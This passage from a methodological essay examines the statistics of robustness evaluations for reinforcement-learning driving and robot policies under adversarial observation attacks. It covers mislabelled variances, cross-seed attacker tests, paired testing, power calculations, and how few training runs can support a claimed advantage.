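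Even a standard deviation of 3 points is surprisingly low for PPO. With 50 drives per seed and a collision rate of 35.6%, chance variation between drives should alone produce 6.8 points. The variances are also lower than expected across the main comparison, where the 15 printed values add up to 0.010 and independent drives would give about 0.03. Perhaps the five seeds shared much of their traffic, or perhaps the printed figure is the variance of the mean, which is five times smaller. Some rates don't fit the stated design either. DARRL's 32.2%, for example, would require 80.5 crashes in 250 drives.

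The CARRL study has the opposite labelling problem. The researchers call their ± figures variances, but SAC_Lag's 6.35 is a standard deviation, since the variance of 0, 0 and 11 is 40.3. They argue that CARRL's low figures, all below 0.6, show that its robustness is systematic. At the largest attack size, its collision rate is 38.67 ± 0.29%. If each run had 200 independent drives, even equally safe policies would differ by about 3.4 points by chance. A stable training method alone therefore can't explain such close agreement. The runs may have shared test traffic, or the figures may come from repeated tests of one policy. SAC_Lag's collision rate at this attack size is 61.33 ± 0.29%, identical to CARRL's success rate. The match may be a coincidence or a copying error, and it affects the smallest of CARRL's reported advantages.

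In the three-filter experiment, the column "Std Collision Rate" lists 0.05 for the attacked policy, which has a collision rate of 0.50. When half of the drives end in a crash, the standard deviation of single drives is 0.50, so the column must report something else. The standard error for 100 drives, 0.50/√100, matches the 0.05, but the same calculation gives 0.046 for the rate of 0.69 in the merge scenario, where the table lists 0.10. Mohan and colleagues also plot a distribution of collision rates for each condition, so they may have calculated the rate for each of several groups of drives and reported the spread of those rates.

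Researchers who have three or five training runs can avoid these problems by reporting the result of every run. The list is short, and readers can use it to calculate whichever measure they need.

### Attackers from other training runs

When a policy and an attacker train together, a good result may hold only for that pair. In *Robust Reinforcement Learning using Adversarial Populations*, Vinitsky, Du and colleagues (2020) tested this on simulated robots. Their attacker adds a small action to the robot's action instead of changing its observations, but the test works for either kind of attack. They trained pairs of policies and attackers with different seeds, then swapped the attackers. The diagonal of the resulting grid shows each policy's result against its own attacker, and the other squares show its results against attackers from other seeds. Each square averages 20 trials.

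The policies did well on the diagonal and very badly elsewhere. The score at the end of training covers only the diagonal. Vinitsky and colleagues explain the failure with the example of a robot that walks east while an attacker produces wind from the north or the south. If the wind always comes from the north during training, the robot learns to lean north, and a south wind then knocks it over.

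Policies trained with three attackers instead of one also held up against attackers from other seeds. Vinitsky and colleagues acknowledge that these attackers may simply have been weaker, so they also tested the policies with changed friction and no attacker. For the one-legged Hopper, the average return over ten seeds was 1,598 after training with three attackers, 913 with one and 472 with none. This supports the explanation that training with three attackers made the Hopper policies more robust. For the four-legged Ant, the returns were almost the same, at 3,272 with three attackers and 3,206 with one.

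CARRL also trains one policy and one attacker in turns, so its low collision rates need the same check. Five training runs give 25 pairings of policy and attacker, and in 20 of them the policy faces an attacker it did not train against. Testing each pairing for 500 drives would take 12,500 drives but no further training. If the collision rate were much higher in those 20 pairings, CARRL would have learned to resist its own attacker rather than rare attacks in general.

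### Testing in identical traffic

Researchers can remove some of the luck from a comparison by giving both policies the same evaluation seeds. Each pair of drives then begins in the same traffic, and a difficult situation counts against both policies. For collision rates, only the drives in which exactly one policy crashes affect the difference. If the first policy alone crashes in b of n drives and the second alone crashes in c, then

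difference = (b − c) / n

standard error = √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n

In the three-filter experiment, the policy crashed 26 times with PCA and 24 times with the autoencoder. If the two filters were tested in unrelated traffic, the difference of 2 points would have a standard error of 6.1 points. If they were tested in the same traffic and 23 drives ended in a crash with both filters, 3 drives would have crashed only with PCA (b) and 1 only with the autoencoder (c), and the standard error would fall to 2.0 points. Matching that precision without pairing would take more than nine times as many drives. The two filters would still be too close to rank, but the paired test would rule out a large difference between them.

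The gain from pairing is smaller when the policies behave very differently. The policy crashed 50 times without a filter and nine times with the average of the three filters. Even if all nine crashes coincided with crashes among the 50, pairing would reduce the standard error only from 5.8 to 4.9 points. Mohan and colleagues fixed their seeds for every condition, so they could have reported how many crashes coincided. RoAd-RL's seed formula also allows this comparison, but the paper's main results table has no error bars.

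The two drives are identical only at the start. Once one car changes lane and the other doesn't, the drivers around them react differently and the drives diverge. A filter that adds random noise should draw its random numbers from a separate source, or it may change the traffic that follows.

Training runs can also be paired, by testing every trained policy with and without the same filter. Pairing removes differences in driving skill that affect both results equally. This often lowers the standard error, but it can also raise it. In the invented example with five training runs from the section on reward recovery, the filter raises the return by 12 points on average. The right standard error for that gain is the paired one, 2.8 points. It is larger than the unpaired figure of 2.5 because the policies that did worst under attack tended to gain most from the filter.

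Giving two different training methods the same seed number probably helps less, because their networks soon take different actions and collect different experience. Corazza and colleagues pair their runs this way. In the traffic-light task, their method has a mean return of 64.2 (95% interval 63.9 to 64.5), and a rival method that is given the harmful pattern in advance has 64.3 (64.1 to 64.6). The paired difference is −0.1 (−0.4 to 0.2). Without pairing, the interval for the difference would have been about ±0.4 instead of ±0.3. In their second task, a simulated medical treatment, pairing made almost no difference.

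Shared traffic makes comparisons more precise, but it can make a single method's average less certain. If five policies all drive through the same 100 situations, an unusually hard set affects all five, and averaging over the policies doesn't remove that effect. Suppose that half of the episode variance in the earlier example comes from the situation itself. The standard error of the mean collision rate is then √(100/5 + 800/100 + 800/500), or 5.4 points, instead of 4.8 with new traffic for every policy. Corazza and colleagues calculate their intervals by resampling training runs, so the intervals don't include the variation from the choice of 50 test episodes. This matters little for ranking two methods, but with another set of episodes the return of 64.2 might change by more than its interval allows for.

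## What three or five training runs can show about a defence

Researchers in reinforcement learning usually train each method three to ten times, and often no more than five. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021) attribute this to computing time, since five runs on each of some 50 Atari games take more than 1,000 days on a graphics card. A comparison between two defences therefore often depends on three to five numbers for each. Whether that is enough depends on how much the trained policies vary and how large the difference between the defences is.

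### The width of the interval

If S training runs give collision rates with a standard deviation s, the 95% t-interval for the method's long-run average is

mean ± t · s / √S

where t comes from the t-distribution and depends on S. In standard deviations, the interval extends this far on either side of the mean:

| Training runs | 2 | 3 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-width | 8.98 s | 2.48 s | 1.24 s | 0.72 s | 0.47 s |

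Suppose a method's policies have an average collision rate of 40%, with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points between training runs. Three runs then give a 95% confidence interval from 3% to 77%, five runs from 21% to 59%, and ten runs from 29% to 51%.

The first few extra runs make the mean more precise and improve the estimate of s, which is very poor with only three runs. Going from three runs to five halves the interval, while the more precise mean alone would narrow it by only 23%. Halving the interval obtained with ten runs takes about 32 runs in total.

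The t-interval assumes that results across runs follow a bell curve, and collision rates often don't. SAC_Lag's clean collision rate in *Sparse Threats, Focused Defense* is consistent with three runs at 0%, 0% and 11%. The t-interval for those rates is −12% to 19%, which is unusable as it stands because a collision rate can't be negative. The three results are more informative because they show that this method sometimes produces a policy that crashes in ordinary traffic.

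### Testing for a difference

The permutation test is the simplest way to compare two methods, and it doesn't assume that results are normally distributed. If the methods are equally good, the labels on the runs are arbitrary, so every way of dividing the runs into two groups was equally likely. The p-value is the share of divisions that produce a difference at least as large as the observed one.

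Six runs can be divided between two methods, three each, in 20 ways. Even if every run of one method beats every run of the other, swapping the two groups gives an equally extreme result. The smallest possible two-sided p-value from a permutation test is therefore 2/20, or 0.10, so three runs per method can't reach the usual threshold of 0.05. The minimum is 2/70, or 0.029, with four runs per method and 2/252, or 0.008, with five.

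Welch's t-test also uses the size of the gap, so it can give a lower p-value with three runs, at the price of assuming a bell curve. It calculates

t = (x̄₁ − x̄₂) / √(s₁²/S₁ + s₂²/S₂)

and allows the two methods to have different standard deviations. Colas and colleagues recommend it for comparing reinforcement-learning methods, but they also show how it can go wrong. They compared two algorithms on a simulated running robot, with five runs each, and obtained a p-value of 0.031. The two algorithms were the same program.

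A test with a threshold of 0.05 should find a false difference in 5% of comparisons between equal methods. To measure the actual rate, they took 42 runs of one algorithm and repeatedly drew two random groups from them. With five runs per group, Welch's test found a false difference slightly more often than it should. A test based on bootstrap intervals did so about 10% of the time, because a few runs represent the full range of outcomes poorly. They advise against using the bootstrap test with fewer than 20 runs.

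Agarwal and colleagues reject significance tests in favour of bootstrap intervals, because readers tend to take a non-significant result as proof of no difference, and because with enough data even a trivial difference becomes significant. Their bootstrap resamples runs from many tasks together, so 26 games with ten runs each give 260 results. Even so, they found that its intervals were too narrow with three runs per game. A driving study with one junction and three runs has only three results to resample, so a t-interval for the difference is safer. It also addresses their main objection to significance tests, because it shows the range of differences that fit the data.

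### How many runs a difference needs

A test may miss a real difference if there are too few runs. Statistical power is the chance that an experiment detects a difference of a given size if it exists. For a power of 80% and a threshold of 0.05, the required number is roughly

runs per method ≈ 2 · (1.96 + 0.84)² · σ² / Δ²

where σ is the standard deviation between runs and Δ is the difference in average collision rate. The 1.96 corresponds to the threshold and the 0.84 to the power. With a σ of 15 points, detecting a difference of 10 points takes about 36 runs per method. A difference of 20 points takes about nine, and one of 30 points about four. The formula is slightly too optimistic for such small numbers, because it ignores the uncertainty in the standard deviations. An exact calculation for the t-test gives about ten and five.

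Low power also distorts the results that reach significance. With five runs per method and standard deviations of 15 points, an observed difference must exceed about 22 points to be significant. If the true difference is 10 points, every significant result overstates it by more than a factor of two. When researchers publish mainly significant results, readers will see exaggerated improvements even if each study was conducted honestly.

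Colas and colleagues compared two variants of one algorithm. With five runs of each, the mean returns were 3,523 and 4,905 and the p-value was 0.10. They calculated that the test had a 51% chance of missing a difference of that size, even though it may look convincing on a graph. With ten runs of each, the means were 3,690 and 5,323 and the p-value was 0.0037.

The formula requires an estimate of σ, and one from a pilot study of five runs can easily be 40% too low. In one of their examples, this error makes seven runs appear sufficient when 17 are needed. They recommend 20 pilot runs per method, four times the number the CARRL researchers report for their whole experiment. Few research groups will run that many, but those with smaller pilots can at least plan for a larger σ than they measured.

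### Five runs or three?

To apply these formulas to CARRL, we need to know how many runs its averages describe. The earlier check of collision rates showed that most of the figures in *Sparse Threats, Focused Defense* fit three runs of 200 drives but not the stated five runs of 500.

PPO's success rate at an ε of 0.03, for example, is 17.83 ± 0.29%. Out of 2,500 drives, 445 successes give 17.80% and 446 give 17.84%, so 17.83% is impossible. Out of 600 drives, 107 successes give exactly 17.83%, and runs of 17.5%, 18.0% and 18.0% also reproduce the standard deviation. The same check at an ε of 0.05 gives:

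| Method | Collision rate | Crashes needed in 2,500 drives | Crashes needed in 600 drives |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAC_Lag | 50.50% | 1,262.5 (impossible) | 303 |
| DARRL | 57.83% | between 1,445 and 1,446 (impossible) | 347 |
| CARRL | 4.40% | 110 | 26.4 (impossible) |

CARRL's 4.40 ± 0.28% fits the stated design. For example, five runs with rates of 4.0%, 4.4%, 4.4%, 4.4% and 4.8% would produce it. Only two sets of rates from three runs of 200 drives would produce SAC_Lag's 50.50 ± 7.21%: 42.5%, 52.5% and 56.5%, or 44.5%, 48.5% and 58.5%. These figures come from the version of the paper online on 5 January 2026. The arithmetic can't explain why so many of the paper's figures don't match the stated design.

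### CARRL and its rivals

Since the number of runs is uncertain, here are the Welch intervals at an ε of 0.05 for both five and three runs per method, with the printed ± figures as standard deviations:

| Difference in collision rate | Estimate | 95% interval, five runs | 95% interval, three runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAC_Lag minus CARRL | 46.1 points | 37 to 55 | 28 to 64 |
| DARRL minus CARRL | 53.4 points | 24 to 83 | −6 to 113 |
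| DARRL minus SAC_Lag | 7.3 points | −22 to 37 | −47 to 61 |

CARRL's advantage over SAC_Lag is clear with either three or five runs. With three, it could be as small as 28 points, which would still be a large improvement.

For DARRL, the three-run interval includes zero and extends past 100 points, an impossible value. The individual runs are again more informative. With S runs, no result can lie more than (S − 1)/√S standard deviations from the mean, so the best of DARRL's three policies crashed in at least 30% of drives and the worst of CARRL's in less than 5%. DARRL's standard deviation is large because some of its policies are bad and others very bad. In the t-test, this spread counts as uncertainty about whether CARRL is better, even though every DARRL policy crashed far more often than any CARRL policy.

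There is no such separation between DARRL and SAC_Lag. DARRL's average is 7.3 points higher, but with five runs the true difference could be anywhere from 22 points in DARRL's favour to 37 against it. This doesn't show that the two methods are equally good. If the true difference were 7.3 points, detecting it with 80% power would take about 92 runs of each method. Giving more runs to the more variable method would take fewer runs in total, about 110 for DARRL and 33 for SAC_Lag.

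Testing many pairs also raises the chance of a false positive. Comparing CARRL with six other methods at three attack sizes takes 18 tests. If all the methods were equally good and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one false positive would be 60%. Colas and colleagues recommend dividing the significance threshold by the number of tests, which gives 0.0028. CARRL's lead over SAC_Lag at an ε of 0.05 is significant at that threshold with five runs (p ≈ 0.0001) but not with three (p ≈ 0.008).

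This correction seems too strict here. It is meant to stop researchers from picking one lucky result out of many, but CARRL has the lower collision rate in all 18 comparisons. The correction would matter much more if someone searched the same table for surprising differences among the other six methods, which form 15 pairs at each attack size.

### Three runs that agreed by chance

A small standard deviation can be due to luck. Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026) tested this in *CRAX*, using a fast simulator for safe reinforcement learning, where robots earn rewards but must keep a separate cost, such as contact with hazards, below a limit. They trained eight methods 20 times on each of eight tasks and calculated how the 95% interval narrows as runs are added. On average, its half-width was about 90% of the mean with two runs, 40% with three and 22% with five. The drop from three runs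 to five is close to the halving that the t-formula predicts.

The interval was narrower with three runs than with 20 on two tasks, one where a robot arm reaches for a target and one where a robot pushes a block to a goal. This was because the first three runs happened to agree and the other 17 did not. A researcher who had stopped at three would have reported a result that looked precise, and readers could not have told from the error bar that more runs would disagree.

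This is particularly likely when a method usually works but occasionally fails completely, as happened on the hardest CRAX tasks. Suppose that one training run in five produces a dangerous policy. Three runs then have a 51% chance of including none of these (0.8³), and five runs a 33% chance. In reverse, if all S runs produce good policies, the 95% upper limit on the share of bad ones is

1 − 0.05^(1/S)

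If no training run produces a bad policy, the 95% upper confidence limit on the method's failure rate is 63% for three runs, 45% for five and 14% for 20. A method that produces three good policies out of three could therefore still fail more often than it works. This calculation doesn't assume a normal distribution, but researchers have to define a bad policy before they look at the results, for example as one that crashes in more than 10% of attacked drives.

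This also limits what we can conclude from CARRL's low standard deviations. Even if all five runs are good, we can't rule out that four in ten CARRL policies would fail.

### The average attack and the worst attack

Training luck may hardly affect one score and strongly affect another from the same experiment. In *Robust Multi-Agent Path Finding under Observation Attacks*, four simulated robots have to reach their goals on a small grid without blocking each other. The better of its two defences, Adv-PPO+MACER, had these success rates with three training seeds:

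| Seed | Mean over 21 attack settings | Worst attack setting |
|---|---|---|
| 42 | 94.6% | 72.5% |
| 7 | 95.1% | 75.8% |
| 123 | 94.6% | 84.2% |
| 95% t-interval | 94.1% to 95.5% | 62.5% to 92.5% |

The mean barely changes because it covers 630 episodes per policy, and many of the attack settings are easy for all three policies. The worst setting has only 30 episodes with four robots each. If the results for all 120 robots were independent, chance in testing alone would produce a standard deviation of about 3.8 points, compared with the observed 6.0. More test episodes would probably narrow the range, but much of it may come from training.

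The number of runs needed depends on which score supports the main claim. If worst-case success has a standard deviation of 6.0 points across runs, detecting a 5-point difference takes about 23 runs per method. Three runs could easily detect the same difference in mean success. Robustness claims usually concern the worst case, so a researcher who bases the number of runs on the mean will choose too few.

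The three seeds also cover only the last stage of training, because all three runs fine-tuned the same policy, which the simpler defence, Adv-PPO, had produced in a single earlier run. Adv-PPO succeeded in 59.2% of cases in its worst setting, and all three fine-tuned policies did better, so fine-tuning very probably improved that particular policy.

This comparison does not establish that the full method beats Adv-PPO in general, because another Adv-PPO run might have scored well above or below 59.2%. If Adv-PPO varies as much between runs as the fine-tuned policies do, the 95% interval for the advantage is about −12 to 48 points. The study's claim that the worst-case gap is "robust to the seed choice" therefore holds only for the fine-tuning seeds, not the whole training process.

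### One success in three

When runs disagree strongly, the choice between mean and median can decide the conclusion. In *RLDiscover*, Li, Ge and colleagues (2026) used a language model to rewrite parts of standard learning algorithms. On a task where a robot arm picks up an object and places it elsewhere, one rewritten program earned returns of 2.9, 2,887.3 and 3.9 with three seeds. The original algorithm averaged 6.8. The rewritten program's mean of 964.7 is far above that figure, but its median of 3.9 is below it.

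| Summary of the three runs | Return | Compared with 6.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 964.7 | 142 times as high |
| Median | 3.9 | 43% lower |
| Best run | 2,887.3 | 425 times as high |

The paper reports the mean as 964.7 ± 1,359.5 and the improvement as a factor of 141. Its standard deviation divides the sum of squared deviations by the number of runs, S. Dividing by S − 1, the usual way to estimate the variation between runs from a sample, gives 1,665. With three runs, dividing by S makes the standard deviation 18% smaller. The three runs are evidence that the new program can sometimes learn the task, but they provide very little information about how often.

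In the same study, the mean return on one driving task in the simulator MetaDrive rose from 147.8 to 323.2, an improvement of 119%. If the standard deviations there also come from dividing by S, the 95% interval for the gain runs from about −200 to 550 points. With three runs, even a gain that more than doubles the return can be statistically indistinguishable from zero.

Agarwal and colleagues recommend the interquartile mean (IQM) for data with extreme results. The IQM drops the lowest and highest quarters of the runs and averages the rest. They designed it for large sets of tasks. Three runs on each of 26 games give 78 results, and averaging the middle 39 or so limits the influence of a few unusual games. In their tests, the IQM needed far fewer runs than the median to detect the same improvement.

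With three runs on a single task, the IQM adds nothing, because it equals either the mean or the median, depending on how the software rounds. A quarter of three is 0.75, and a program that rounds this down removes no runs and returns the ordinary mean. Their formula keeps half of the runs, rounded down, which leaves only the middle one, the median. For the robot arm, the IQM would therefore be either 964.7 or 3.9.

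With five runs, the interquartile mean (IQM), as usually rounded, leaves out the lowest and highest results. If the collision rates are 8%, 14%, 18%, 26% and 90%, the IQM is 19.3%, and it would be the same if the worst policy crashed in 27% of drives instead of 90%. This robustness to outliers is useful when one game has an odd scoring system, but in a safety test it hides the worst policy, just as it hides the worst episodes. A driving study with a single scenario should therefore report the ordinary mean and the result of each run.

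### Testing only the median or the best policy

Some researchers train several policies but attack only one. In *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness*, Nakanishi, Kubo and colleagues (2025) report results under attack for the "median seed models" of each method, with 20 episodes per attack. Attacking one policy saves a lot of computing, because the strongest attackers must be trained separately against each policy. Choosing the median policy is also fairer than choosing the best.

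The figures after the ± sign in Nakanishi and colleagues' main table describe only how one network's return varies between episodes. On the one-legged Hopper, the worst score under any attack was 3,212 ± 4 for their method, VALT-EPS, and 3,198 ± 2 for a rival, SAC-PPO. With 20 episodes each, the 14-point difference is about 14 standard errors, so the VALT-EPS network is almost certainly better than the SAC-PPO network under these attacks. But the comparison includes only one network per method, and another training run could easily change a return of 3,200 by more than 14. Their training graphs show the variation between seeds, but only for returns without an attack.

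The median policy also has to be chosen by some measure, and a policy that is average in clean traffic may not be average under attack. In the invented example from the section on reward recovery, the median policy by clean return is the second of the five. Its return under attack with the filter was 21, compared with an average of 18 for all five, and the filter closed 64% of its gap instead of 50%. Even if the median is chosen by performance under attack, reporting only that policy leaves out the ones that did worse, which make up nearly half of all runs.

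Reporting the best run is more misleading. If collision rates follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 15 points, the best of five runs averages 17 points below the method's mean. A new method run five times would therefore appear, on average, 17 points safer than an equally good rival run once.

Agarwal and colleagues found a related effect in published results on Atari games. The published scores for one method, CURL, were the maximum reached during training, while those for another, DER, were taken at the end of training. CURL appeared to be better. When Agarwal and colleagues used the maximum for DER too, it scored far above CURL's published result.

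If a company trains several policies and releases only the best, the best run is the right one to report. The chosen policy then needs a second test in new traffic, for the same reason a chosen attacker does. The paper should also state how many policies the researchers trained.

### When a few runs are enough

The best argument for using only three or five runs is that some effects are very large. CARRL's advantage over SAC_Lag at an ε of 0.05 is more than six times the larger of the two standard deviations, so more runs would hardly change the conclusion. The money for those runs might be better spent on a stronger attack or a fairer baseline.

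A single run can also refute a claim about every policy trained with a certain defence. If the claim is that all such policies crash in less than 5% of attacked drives, one policy that crashes in 25 of 100 disproves it. A single policy that crashes in 2% of drives doesn't show that the others stay below 5%, so a few runs are more useful for refuting such a claim than for supporting it.

Tomilin and colleagues argue that runs beyond the fifth add little on most of their tasks, since each takes as much computation as the first but narrows the interval less. They still used ten runs for their main results, and on three of the eight tasks the interval's half-width with ten runs was still about 30% of the mean. They also show that more runs make a ranking more precise but can't correct it if the comparison was unfair. Lowering one training setting from 0.3 to 0.1 raised the reward of three methods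 on the block-pushing task from between 25 and 34 to about 81, enough to overtake the previous leader.

For simple simulators, cost is a weaker reason to stop at three or five runs than it used to be. CRAX runs its physics on a graphics card, and its full evaluation of hundreds of training runs takes two weeks on a single card, compared with close to a year on the older benchmark it builds on. Driving policies that take a short list of numbers as input should be able to benefit from similar methods. Policies that learn from camera images in a detailed city simulator will remain expensive to train, and three runs may be all that a university group can afford.

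The differences that matter in practice are often moderate. Once several defences prevent most crashes, choosing between them depends on whether a policy trained with one of them crashes in 5% or 10% of attacked drives, and whether that defence sometimes produces a much worse policy. Three runs are too few to determine either unless the policies are extremely consistent, which three runs also can't establish.

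### What each number of runs supports

The table below shows the smallest difference that a t-test assuming equal standard deviations detects 80% of the time. The last column shows the chance that a fault affecting one training run in five appears in none of the experiment's runs.

| Runs per method | Detectable difference | Chance of missing the fault | What the results can support |
|---|---|---|---|
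| 1 | none | 80% | how one network drives; disproof of a claim about all networks |
| 3 | 3.1 standard deviations | 51% | very large differences, if the results roughly follow a bell curve |
| 5 | 2.0 standard deviations | 33% | large differences, even without a bell curve if the two sets of results don't overlap |
| 10 | 1.3 standard deviations | 11% | most differences that would matter to a user |
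| 20 | 0.9 standard deviations | 1% | moderate differences, bootstrap intervals and a rough estimate of how often training fails |

With a standard deviation of 15 points, three runs can reliably detect only differences above about 46 points, and 20 runs only those above about 14. These figures assume that the researchers test each policy for enough drives and choose the number of runs in advance. Someone who adds runs until the p-value falls below 0.05 will eventually find a difference even between identical methods.

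A research group with a limited budget can try each defence in a few runs, then give the promising ones more runs. RLDiscover uses a scheme of this kind. It screens each program with one short run, gives the better ones two longer runs, and tests the best five with three full runs each, which takes 4 to 10 hours on a graphics card per program. Li and colleagues estimate that testing all 230 programs in full would have taken about 1,330 hours, 15 times as long as this scheme.

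In the last stage, the program with the best result in the three full runs wins, and its published score apparently comes from those same runs. If the five finalists were equally good, the winner's score would on average be about 0.7 standard deviations too high. Others can easily avoid this bias by training the winner three more times with new seeds and publishing only those results.
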